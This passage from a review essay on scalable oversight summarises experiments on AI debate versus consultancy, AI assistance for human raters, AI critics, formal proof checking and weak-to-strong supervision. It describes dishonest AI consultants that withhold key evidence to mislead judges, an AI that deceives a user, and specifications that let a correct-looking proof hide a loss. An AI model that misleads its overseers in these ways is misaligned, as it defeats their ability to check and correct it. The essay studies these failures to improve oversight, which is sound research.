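| Judge followed a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
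| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge stopped right after changing their mind | 8% | 4% |
| Honest expert failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

The percentages imply only about 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies, so each figure rests on a handful of cases.

In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or just after changing their mind. Nobody could then answer the argument that had persuaded the judge. If another round had corrected all of these mistakes, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. Judges could learn to wait, but the organisers could also require an extra round, which would take no practice.

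The most common cause was the honest debater's failure to use the evidence. Even a skilled judge couldn't reliably correct for this, because the judge can't see the evidence that the debater leaves out. Better debaters would make this mistake less often, but a better dishonest debater would also be harder to refute.

The main problem with consultancy gets worse as the expert improves, because a more skilled liar is better at leaving out the passage that matters and no opponent is there to supply it. In their meetings, judges advised each other to ask for the lines around a quotation, request passages from parts of the story the consultant hadn't mentioned, and argue for the other answer to see how the consultant responded. These checking skills might work on any expert with a text, but the judge in the Pashkov consultancy tried something similar for eleven rounds and still got the answer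 wrong.

Other advice applied only to GPT-4. Judges recommended asking it to summarise the whole story, because it often revealed the right answer even when it was supposed to argue for the wrong one. This advice relies on output familiarity, and it would stop being useful once a model learned to argue consistently for the wrong side.

### Debate with stronger debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a larger experiment with the same kind of story and AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy matches the earlier study and is based on 953 judgments, although on only 47 questions. The advantage was significant both when judges read a finished transcript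 and when they could ask questions.

The researchers made some debaters more persuasive by having a model write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model, without access to the right answer, rated most convincing. Model judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because this helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. Making consultants more persuasive in the same way made judges less accurate. In a smaller test, human judges were also less accurate with weaker debaters.

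This matters for an overseer who isn't improving, because progress in AI could raise her accuracy if she judges two debaters. With a consultant, she has to become a better judge just to maintain her accuracy as the AI gets more persuasive. The result is limited because the debaters' only advantage over the judges was having read the story, and because developers had trained the underlying models to be honest. Khan and colleagues warn that debate may work differently with deceptive models.

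The judges' mistakes support the idea that the debaters were limiting the judges' accuracy. In 67% of the debates that were judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. In 74% of the consultancies that were judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge's inattention contributed to a quarter of the mistakes in debates. Combining the judgments of six people per question, weighted by confidence, removed many of the errors and raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. An organisation that can afford six judges may improve accuracy more by pooling their judgments than by training any one of them.

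Khan and colleagues gave judges no feedback after the initial training, to reduce the effects of learning. Before the main test, the judges had worked through seven batches of questions over five weeks. Their accuracy in debates they read as finished transcripts stayed between 86% and 92% across the experiments, but the questions, models and instructions changed from batch to batch, which could have hidden a learning effect. The judges were also the best 21 of 30 candidates, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions.

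### Why short debates failed

Two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, from the same New York group as Michael's, found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about these stories. Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their own debates worked better. Their debates could always go another round, so debaters had to expect a challenge to any false claim, and judges could ask questions. Their judges also couldn't see the story, whereas Parrish's had 90 seconds to skim it and may have learned more from that than from the debate.

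Khan's results point towards the last explanation. People who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who read a finished transcript. Extra rounds didn't help model judges either, and made the weaker ones less accurate. Debate seems to be good at bringing the judge evidence she didn't have. The firm-offer section would be evidence of this kind for the shop owner.

Whether debate helps is less clear when the judge has all the evidence but can't make sense of it, as would often happen to a person overseeing a long proof or a large program. Khan's team had GPT-4 debate exam questions with a weaker model, Claude 2, as the judge, and found no improvement. A 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which covered mathematics, coding and logic, found smaller gains from debate or none when weak models could see everything they were judging.

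### Judges who already have an opinion

Almost none of Michael's judges had any view about the stories, which they hadn't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead chose a subject on which people had strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge specific claims, for example about how well homemade masks work. The judges gave an answer, heard from one or two copies of GPT-4o over three rounds, and answered again.

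Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream beliefs, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, which was not a significant difference. Debate helped both groups about equally, raising their accuracy by about seven points. The gap was wider for the mainstream group because consultancy made them less accurate and made sceptics more accurate. A direct test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive.

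Rahman and colleagues' results let us work out how often judges resisted a consultant who argued for the wrong answer. In 230 such sessions, 61% of judges started with the right answer but only 37% finished with it. That 37% is almost the same as the share who caught wrong answers in Recchia's experiment with GPT-3.5. When the consultant argued for the right answer, 16% of judges rejected it.

Each person judged about nine debates and seven consultancies on average, but Rahman and colleagues do not report whether judging improved over them. Three studies therefore show that debate helps human judges within a session, but none of them shows whether those judges got better at judging debates.

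### When a critic helps a weak model

Models can also judge debates, and developers need them to, because people can't read every answer a model produces in training. In Khan's experiment, people judged debates with 88% accuracy, compared with 76% for the best model judge. In Rahman's, GPT-4o did about as well as people, and reached 78.5% when told to take on a human participant's background and beliefs.

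*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the harder case in which the judge can see everything. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judges also made this decision after seeing only the defence.

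The table uses macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Tasks the judge could solve alone | Gain from the critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
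| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are significant, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler instruction. In these three pairings, the critic mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. The judges' catch rate rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their false override rate hardly changed.

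One success involved a program that had to build a tree, a set of points branching out from a root, with a given total. Each point has a count of the points in the branch that starts there, including itself, and the total is the sum of these counts. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program would accept a request for 3. Without the critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum and gave a failing case, the judge worked through it and rejected the program.

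In one failure with gpt-oss, the judge approved an incorrect program even though the critic had correctly said that it gave the wrong output when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such case.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show whether meeting only one would help.

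*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiment, describes the result as a capability threshold, below which judges gained nothing from debate. This fits the three code pairings, where only the strongest judge benefited. But three pairings are very few, and according to the paper, a judge's raw ability doesn't predict whether debate will help. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of its puzzles, yet it gained as much as a judge that could solve 65% of its programming problems. A judge that is strong enough to use the criticism can also fail to benefit, if the criticism contains nothing it couldn't have worked out itself. This may be part of the reason gpt-oss-20B gained nothing, since it was already about as good as its critic at recognising correct programs.

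Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. This fits Khan's finding that extra rounds didn't help, but it seems to conflict with Michael's finding that people often stopped too early. A likely reason for the difference is that Michael's debaters brought new evidence from the story in each round, while these judges could see the whole problem from the start.

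### Training a weak judge

These results suggest that training should teach a weak judge to test each criticism, by running the case the critic says will fail or recalculating the disputed step. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any judges, so this is still a hypothesis. The benefit would also be limited if the critic is no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, because the judge would mostly be checking objections that don't add much. A developer could find out whether the critic or the judge is the problem by testing each separately on a few hundred answers whose correctness is already known.

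Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from Michael's human debates. It became more accurate when trained on the correct answers alone, reaching about the level of Claude 2.1, a stronger judge, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. The researchers suspect that weak models have trouble weighing arguments, and that copying a person's reasoning doesn't teach them to do it.

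They also put up to four past debates, with the correct answers, into the judge's instructions. This raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six percentage points but lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-3.5-Turbo could learn from hundreds of training examples, however, so a judge that gains nothing from debate today might still be trainable.

This is the clearest evidence of learning in any of these debate experiments, though the judge that learned was a model. It had correct answers to learn from, so the problem of practising when nobody knows the answer remains. It also learned from debates about short stories, and nobody tested whether it judged anything else better afterwards. An experiment could train gpt-oss-20B to trace critics' counterexamples through programs with known faults, then test it on logic puzzles. If the critic started to help there too, the judge would have learned to check criticism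 in general, not just to find bugs.

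## Tools and AI assistants for the overseer

Practice takes time, and in most experiments so far people gained little from it. A tool can change an overseer's catch rate the day she starts using it. Suppose the shop owner wants to check the chatbot's claim that the wholesaler may withdraw his offer. A search tool could find the section on firm offers for her to read. A second AI could tell her that the chatbot is wrong and explain why. If her question were about arithmetic, a program could recalculate the answer, and she wouldn't have to judge it.

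These tools fail in different ways. If the search misses the section, the overseer is mostly no worse off than before. A mistaken verdict from the second AI could lead her to a wrong answer on a question she would otherwise have got right. The program is reliable, but it checks only what its author thought to check.

### Assistance that made people agree with the AI

Shi and colleagues tested AI assistance for overseers on the 3,957 safety-related questions from the first section, collecting 35,613 judgments from 416 people. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, and others whether a household robot should refuse a task. For each question, three people answered unaided, three answered with one kind of assistance, and three with another. Each group of three was treated as a committee, and its most common answer counted as the committee's answer.

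In one kind of assistance, Sonnet wrote its three most likely answers with a short reason for each. Raters saw them in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that they couldn't tell which one Sonnet rated most likely and pick it for that reason. In the other kind, Gemini split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then split the unsolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

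| | Accuracy | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 24% |
| With Sonnet's three suggestions | 61.7% | 20.6% | 16% |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 22% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 64.5% | 21.8% | 11% |

The rates come from comparing the committees' answers with ones that the models gave separately. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

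Both kinds of assistance cut the catch rate by about two fifths but hardly changed overall accuracy. On accuracy alone, Gemini's subtasks even look like a success. Gemini by itself was right about 63.4% of the time, and the committee beat that by a point with the subtasks but did not beat it unaided. Per 1,000 questions, the assisted committee corrected about 53 fewer of Gemini's errors and wrongly overrode about 73 fewer of its right answers. If accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the committee did better without help.

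AI assistance often lowers accuracy in safety work. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. But both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions, drawn from legislation and medicine, about when to treat groups of people differently. On a set of factual questions, Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points, probably in part because the assistant had no web search.

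### Missing the right answer on the screen

When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong, the right answer was often among its other suggestions, but raters rarely picked it. Of the raters who chose one of its suggestions in these cases, 11% chose the right one on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which of two replies a user would prefer.

Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, but its reasons may have revealed it. In one conversation, a user asked an AI which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The AI chose "statistically less likely", which assumes the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the AI said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters recognised the deception. Sonnet thought "not deceptive" was 95% likely, and explained that the AI had truthfully said what it didn't know. Its only reason for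 the right answer was that "one could argue" the earlier reply had implied a male user. Two of the three raters who read these reasons chose the wrong answer.

Gemini's subtasks were supposed to leave the difficult parts to people. But on a set of questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

Splitting up a question also created new ways to get it wrong. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of Danish musician and 60 years after a Danish film producer. Gemini found the answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, when it worked alone, and so did one of the three unaided raters. The raters with subtasks never saw Gemini's final answer. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they named three different wrong directors.

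Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people to conditions at random. The assisted raters may therefore have been less able or less careful. However, weaker raters should have done worse on all kinds of questions, and the assisted raters did better on those the model got right. Greater deference to the model would explain both changes.

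The paper mentions no feedback to raters and doesn't analyse whether they improved from one question to the next. Each rater made about 86 judgments on average. Analysing these in the order they were made might show whether raters learned to resist bad suggestions or gave in to them more as the session went on.

### When people adopt good suggestions

Both kinds of assistance came from an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026; not the Xu of the dermatology study). The researchers gave people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the model was least confident. On the 122 questions in the final test, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

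Most of the gain in accuracy came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could easily be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Unlike in Shi's experiment, the catch rate at least didn't fall. This may be because the questions were very hard for people, and someone who has no idea of the answer can't be talked out of it. The sample is also small, so the two results may not conflict.

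Subtasks helped with questions that split naturally into parts, such as finding facts in a long story. They failed on questions about deception. To decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced subtasks about the gardening advice and none about the AI's behaviour. Shi's team later had the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it.

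### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A designer can hide the suggestions instead of improving them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an unaided person.

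The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, and where people did better than it did. They showed nine groups of people different parts of the assistant's output and gave a tenth group no help.

| What people saw | Right when the assistant was right | Right when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
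| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict accepted many of its mistakes. People who saw only the evidence did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong.

The harm from showing the full output is well established (p < 0.001). The benefit of showing only the evidence is less certain. The evidence-only version was the only one of nine that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and with that many versions, a result like this would occur by chance about one time in five. The idea is still plausible, because an assistant can find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who reads the page first may avoid that mistake.

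Recchia, by contrast, found that online research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. This may differ from Jain's result because Recchia's participants had read GPT-4's answer before they started looking and could have searched for support for it, while Jain's participants had no verdict to support.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested people who had to choose the legal provision for a report of illegal online content, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some got a conventional explanation of the AI's choice. Others got "evaluative" assistance, which helps people weigh the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the correct provision were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance (95% interval 4 to 28). That would raise a 20% chance of choosing correctly to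 about 73%. People had the most trouble when the AI's provision was almost right, which is also what made the shop owner's chatbot so convincing.

A tool can also help people decide where to look. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual interface for examining large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a short, timed task, people found more of the problematic explanations with it than with a simpler tool.

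### As people improve, the help can start to hurt

Jain's team repeated their experiments with the same pool of people after many of them had practised. Unaided people judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly in the first wave and 82.7% in the last. The gain is larger than any in the debate or sandwiching studies, but the team compared two groups from one pool and didn't follow individuals. The better raters may have been more likely to come back, and some people had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

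By then, evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences. People's unaided accuracy on those had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and showing them the assistant's full output with its confidence now lowered it to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers must keep adapting assistance to the people using it. Better judges have more correct answers that a tool could lead them to change, so a company that tests a tool on new staff could make its experienced staff less accurate without noticing.

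Practice may also partly explain the study's best result. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of unaided people decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%. It was 91.3% when the voters had seen the evidence, but some of them had taken part in earlier rounds, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this experience may have contributed.

Dividing the work by confidence was much less useful elsewhere. Xu and colleagues gained at most 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. Shi's team tested 260 combinations, and even the best rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer did 0.3 points worse, on average, than always using the better of the two. The method works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On Xu's deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

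### AI critics and their false alarms

Researchers were training AI systems to find flaws well before these experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to write summaries with a subtle, deliberate flaw. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time when they could read eight criticisms from a model.

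The people who had written the misleading summaries then judged the reviewers' criticisms. They considered 73% valid when reviewers worked alone and 71% when reviewers had help. But reviewers with help made more criticisms, so invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96. All the summaries were flawed, so we can't infer how often the critic would have persuaded reviewers that a good one was flawed.

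In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. Contractors planted bugs in programs, and CriticGPT found substantially more of them than did other contractors, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT found a weakness in a program that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The program checked whether the file's location began with those characters, so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". Because the criticism was so specific, a reviewer who had missed the weakness could test it within a minute by creating such a folder, without having to take CriticGPT's word for it.

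CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. When contractors edited its reviews, the results were more thorough than reviews by people alone and contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own reviews. The contractors often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so their job had largely changed from finding bugs in the program to finding errors in CriticGPT's review.

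CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without a criticism, a second contractor rated only 6% of the answers rated flawless that low. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% excludes answers in which it found no problem, and some people may have believed a false criticism.

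Later AI critics can take on checks that human reviewers often skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for reading a paper's code and noticing where it didn't match the paper. One thought this was the only thing the AI reviewers did better than humans. These are individual comments, but they fit Queen's experiment, in which reviewers without an AI to search the records found almost none of the planted errors.

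Someone still has to judge the critic, and experts do this imperfectly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the errors researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, they would beat the deference baseline only if the AI were right less than about 81% of the time.

### What a proof checker guarantees

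A proof checker tests whether an argument is sound, so nobody has to judge that themselves. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, which gives every symbol an exact meaning and allows only certain steps from one line to the next. A small program called the kernel then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. This works for proofs of any length, regardless of the writer's skill or honesty.

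If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, unless the kernel has a bug or the author slipped in an extra assumption. Lean can list the assumptions that a proof uses. An overseer can therefore catch practically every error of reasoning in a proof without being able to follow a single page of it. Proof checking is the only tool in this section whose reliability doesn't decline as the overseen system becomes more persuasive.

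AI systems can write such proofs too. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote its proofs in Lean. The kernel could check the proofs, but not whether people had translated the problems into Lean correctly.

People can also prove things about programs, because a program's behaviour follows from its code by fixed rules. A proof can cover every input, while testing tries only some. A well-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, its developers completed a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification says, and they found and fixed bugs along the way.

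### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker doesn't check whether the statement proved is the right one. Suppose the shop owner asks an AI for a program that sorts her price list, along with a proof that it works. The AI proves that the program's output is always in ascending order, and the checker accepts the proof. The program could still return an empty list every time, since an empty list is never out of order. If she also requires the output to contain every price on the original list, the program could add prices that weren't on it. The statement she needs is that the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the same prices as the original list, each the same number of times.

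Definitions can also mislead her. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, because natural numbers can't be negative. If an AI recorded her revenue and costs as natural numbers, it could easily prove that revenue minus costs is never below zero, and the proof would be correct even if she were losing money.

Real guarantees also have limits of this kind. The original seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. A faulty chip could still make the system fail, and code that matches its specification can still do the wrong thing if the specification is wrong.

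The overseer now reads a statement that may be a few lines long instead of a proof that may run to thousands. That is much less to read, but she has to think of any missing condition herself, which is the kind of judgment *Judging Is Not Enumerating* describes as hard.

An overseer could practise finding gaps in specifications and get good feedback. A teacher could take a sound specification, delete one condition and ask her what could now go wrong. If she saw no problem, the teacher could show her a program that meets the weakened specification by just returning an empty list. She would learn from this even if the programs she later had to oversee were far beyond her. An experiment could test whether people trained this way find more gaps in specifications they haven't seen before, without objecting to more of the complete ones.

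### How far mechanical checks extend

Outside mathematics and code, programs can still check parts of an answer. In Jain's study, a program confirmed that each quotation came word for word from a web page. The interface showed people that the quotations were genuine, with a warning that the evidence might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant. A similar check could stop a chatbot from citing court cases that don't exist, but it couldn't show whether a real case applies.

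A proof checker could go further if somebody wrote the law, including the section on firm offers, in a formal language. The checker could then confirm that the wholesaler is bound, assuming he is a merchant and signed the record. A person would have to establish those facts and decide whether the formal version captured what the legislature meant by words such as "merchant".

Medicine and forecasting are harder still, because their conclusions depend mostly on evidence about the world rather than on deduction. A proof that a treatment will work can reach a false conclusion if its assumptions about the patient are wrong.

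A checker might not have prevented the shop owner's original mistake either. If someone had entered only the general rule on offers, the checker would have accepted the chatbot's conclusion.

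## Weak models as supervisors of stronger ones

When no program can check an answer, developers often use another model to judge it during training. If the model in training is the strongest they have, its judge has to be weaker. In a debate, a weak judge gets arguments for both sides before it decides. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a harder setup, in which they trained a strong model on a weak model's unaided answers, including the wrong ones.

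### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues trained a small teacher model on the correct labels for half of a set of questions. They then trained a much larger student model on the teacher's labels for the other half. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as a copy of itself trained on correct labels.

They repeated this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred.

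| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Bootstrapping, especially for the larger students |
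| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without ratings: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students nearly always beat their teachers, but they did worst at reward modelling, the task closest to what a chatbot's overseer does.

The confidence loss changes what the student is trying to match. In plain training, the target is the teacher's label. With the confidence loss, it is a mixture:

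target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own verdict

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own answer, rose to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the teacher gives the correct answer a probability of only 20%, but the student already picks it, so the student's answer counts as 100%. The target probability becomes 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100%, or 80%. If the teacher gives the correct answer 80% and the student picks a different one, the target falls to 20%. The method therefore helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. For the smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training.

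In bootstrapping, the small model labels training examples for a somewhat larger one, which then labels new examples for the next model up. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. This helped with chess, but only a little with language questions and not at all with reward modelling.

### What the student already knew

A student model can surpass its teacher partly because the student's earlier training often covered the subject. A large model trained on millions of web pages has probably seen most of the facts in a school science quiz, so the teacher's labels only have to show it what the task is.

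This makes a high PGR less impressive than it sounds. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a small model that answered 43.1% of quiz questions correctly taught a larger one, OLMo2-13B. The larger model scored 73.8% before any training and 81.2% after training on correct answers, so by the usual formula its PGR was already 0.81 before the small model taught it. Training on the small model's answers raised its score to 74.7% and its PGR to 0.83.

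Weak labels can also make a strong model worse. When Burns and colleagues trained strong chess models on a much weaker model's moves, some did worse than the same models with no puzzle training. A fair test of a weak supervisor should therefore report how well the strong model does without the supervisor's labels, as well as how well the supervisor does.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The other reason a student can surpass its teacher is that the student can learn the teacher's mistakes only if they follow a pattern, and some don't.

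Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 cases in which a seller promised in writing to keep an offer open, got nothing in return and then withdrew it. The seller may withdraw in the 800 cases where it isn't a merchant, but not in the 200 where it is. The stronger model trained on these labels can tell the two kinds of seller apart, and it learns to give each kind the label that the weak model gave it more often.

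| Teacher's mistakes on the 800 other sellers | Teacher's mistakes on the 200 merchants | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| 120 | 80 | 80% | 100% |
| 80 | 120 | 80% | 80% |
| 0 | 200 | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, the teacher is wrong about one case in five for each kind of seller. Most labels for each kind are still right, so the student learns both rules. The same is true in the second row. In the third, most of the labels for merchants are wrong, so the student learns the wrong rule and applies it even to the 80 merchants that the teacher got right. The teacher's accuracy is the same in every row. In the last two rows, a hundred times as many labels would not help the student.

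Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in experiments. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the errors came from flipping correct labels at random, but improved very little when the labels were equally accurate and had errors the students could easily reproduce. In an extreme version, each question included a sentence stating the teacher's verdict, so the student could easily copy it. The average PGR on language questions fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, or from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

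In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this encouraging result may not hold when people are the teachers, because a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes.

Theorists have since tried to say how much a student can gain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the basic result in this form:

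student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, so a student gains by disagreeing with its teacher. The correction term ε can be as large as the misfit. In the third row of the table, the student disagrees with its teacher about 160 cases, but it gains nothing because it is right about 80 and wrong about the other 80.

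Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the teacher's error doesn't determine how well the student does either. For a simple kind of student, they construct two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the teachers' largest error. They also prove that nobody can always tell such situations apart without correct labels. In one pair of examples, the teachers' labels and the students' predictions are identical, but the student beats its teacher in one and does worse than its teacher in the other. If the shop owner trained a model on her own judgments about contracts, she might be unable to tell from its answers whether it had learned her misconceptions.

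Students also do worse when the questions change after training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that after such a change, strong models given plain training often did worse than their weak teachers, which rarely happened in the 2023 experiment. Their remedy uses several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each. It did over 30% better on the changed tasks than the alternatives they tried. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that have picked up a misleading pattern from unbalanced data, and proposes retraining the student on the examples the student is most confident about.

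That remedy, like the confidence loss, relies on the student's confidence being justified. The student's confidence can't be justified if it shares a misconception with the teacher, and shared misconceptions may be becoming more common. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

### What practice means for a weak model

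A person practises by judging answers and finding out which judgments were wrong. The closest equivalent for a weak model is more training on correct labels. This usually makes the model a better judge, but weak supervision is supposed to work without correct labels.

Having the weak model label more examples for the student takes fewer resources, but it teaches the weak model nothing and has mixed effects on the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues from simple regression models that the number of teacher-labelled examples matters even when the student is no larger than its teacher. More labels help cancel out the teacher's random mistakes, but they also give the student more opportunity to learn the predictable ones. Burns and colleagues point out that a student that exactly fitted an unlimited number of its teacher's labels would have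 a PGR of zero. In their experiments, large students started to pick up their teachers' mistakes before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language questions by about 0.15, but the researchers could find that moment only by using the correct labels.

Training could also help identify which of a weak model's labels are reliable. In 2023 experiments, keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% or 80% accurate. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's answers was right. They then applied it to other questions and trained the student on the answers the network rated most likely to be right.

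OLMo2-13B had barely gained from its teacher's unfiltered answers, but it reached 80.9% with the filtered ones, almost as high as the 81.2% it got from correct answers. On these quizzes, filtered answers did as well as correct ones in five of the eight teacher-student pairs and significantly better in one.

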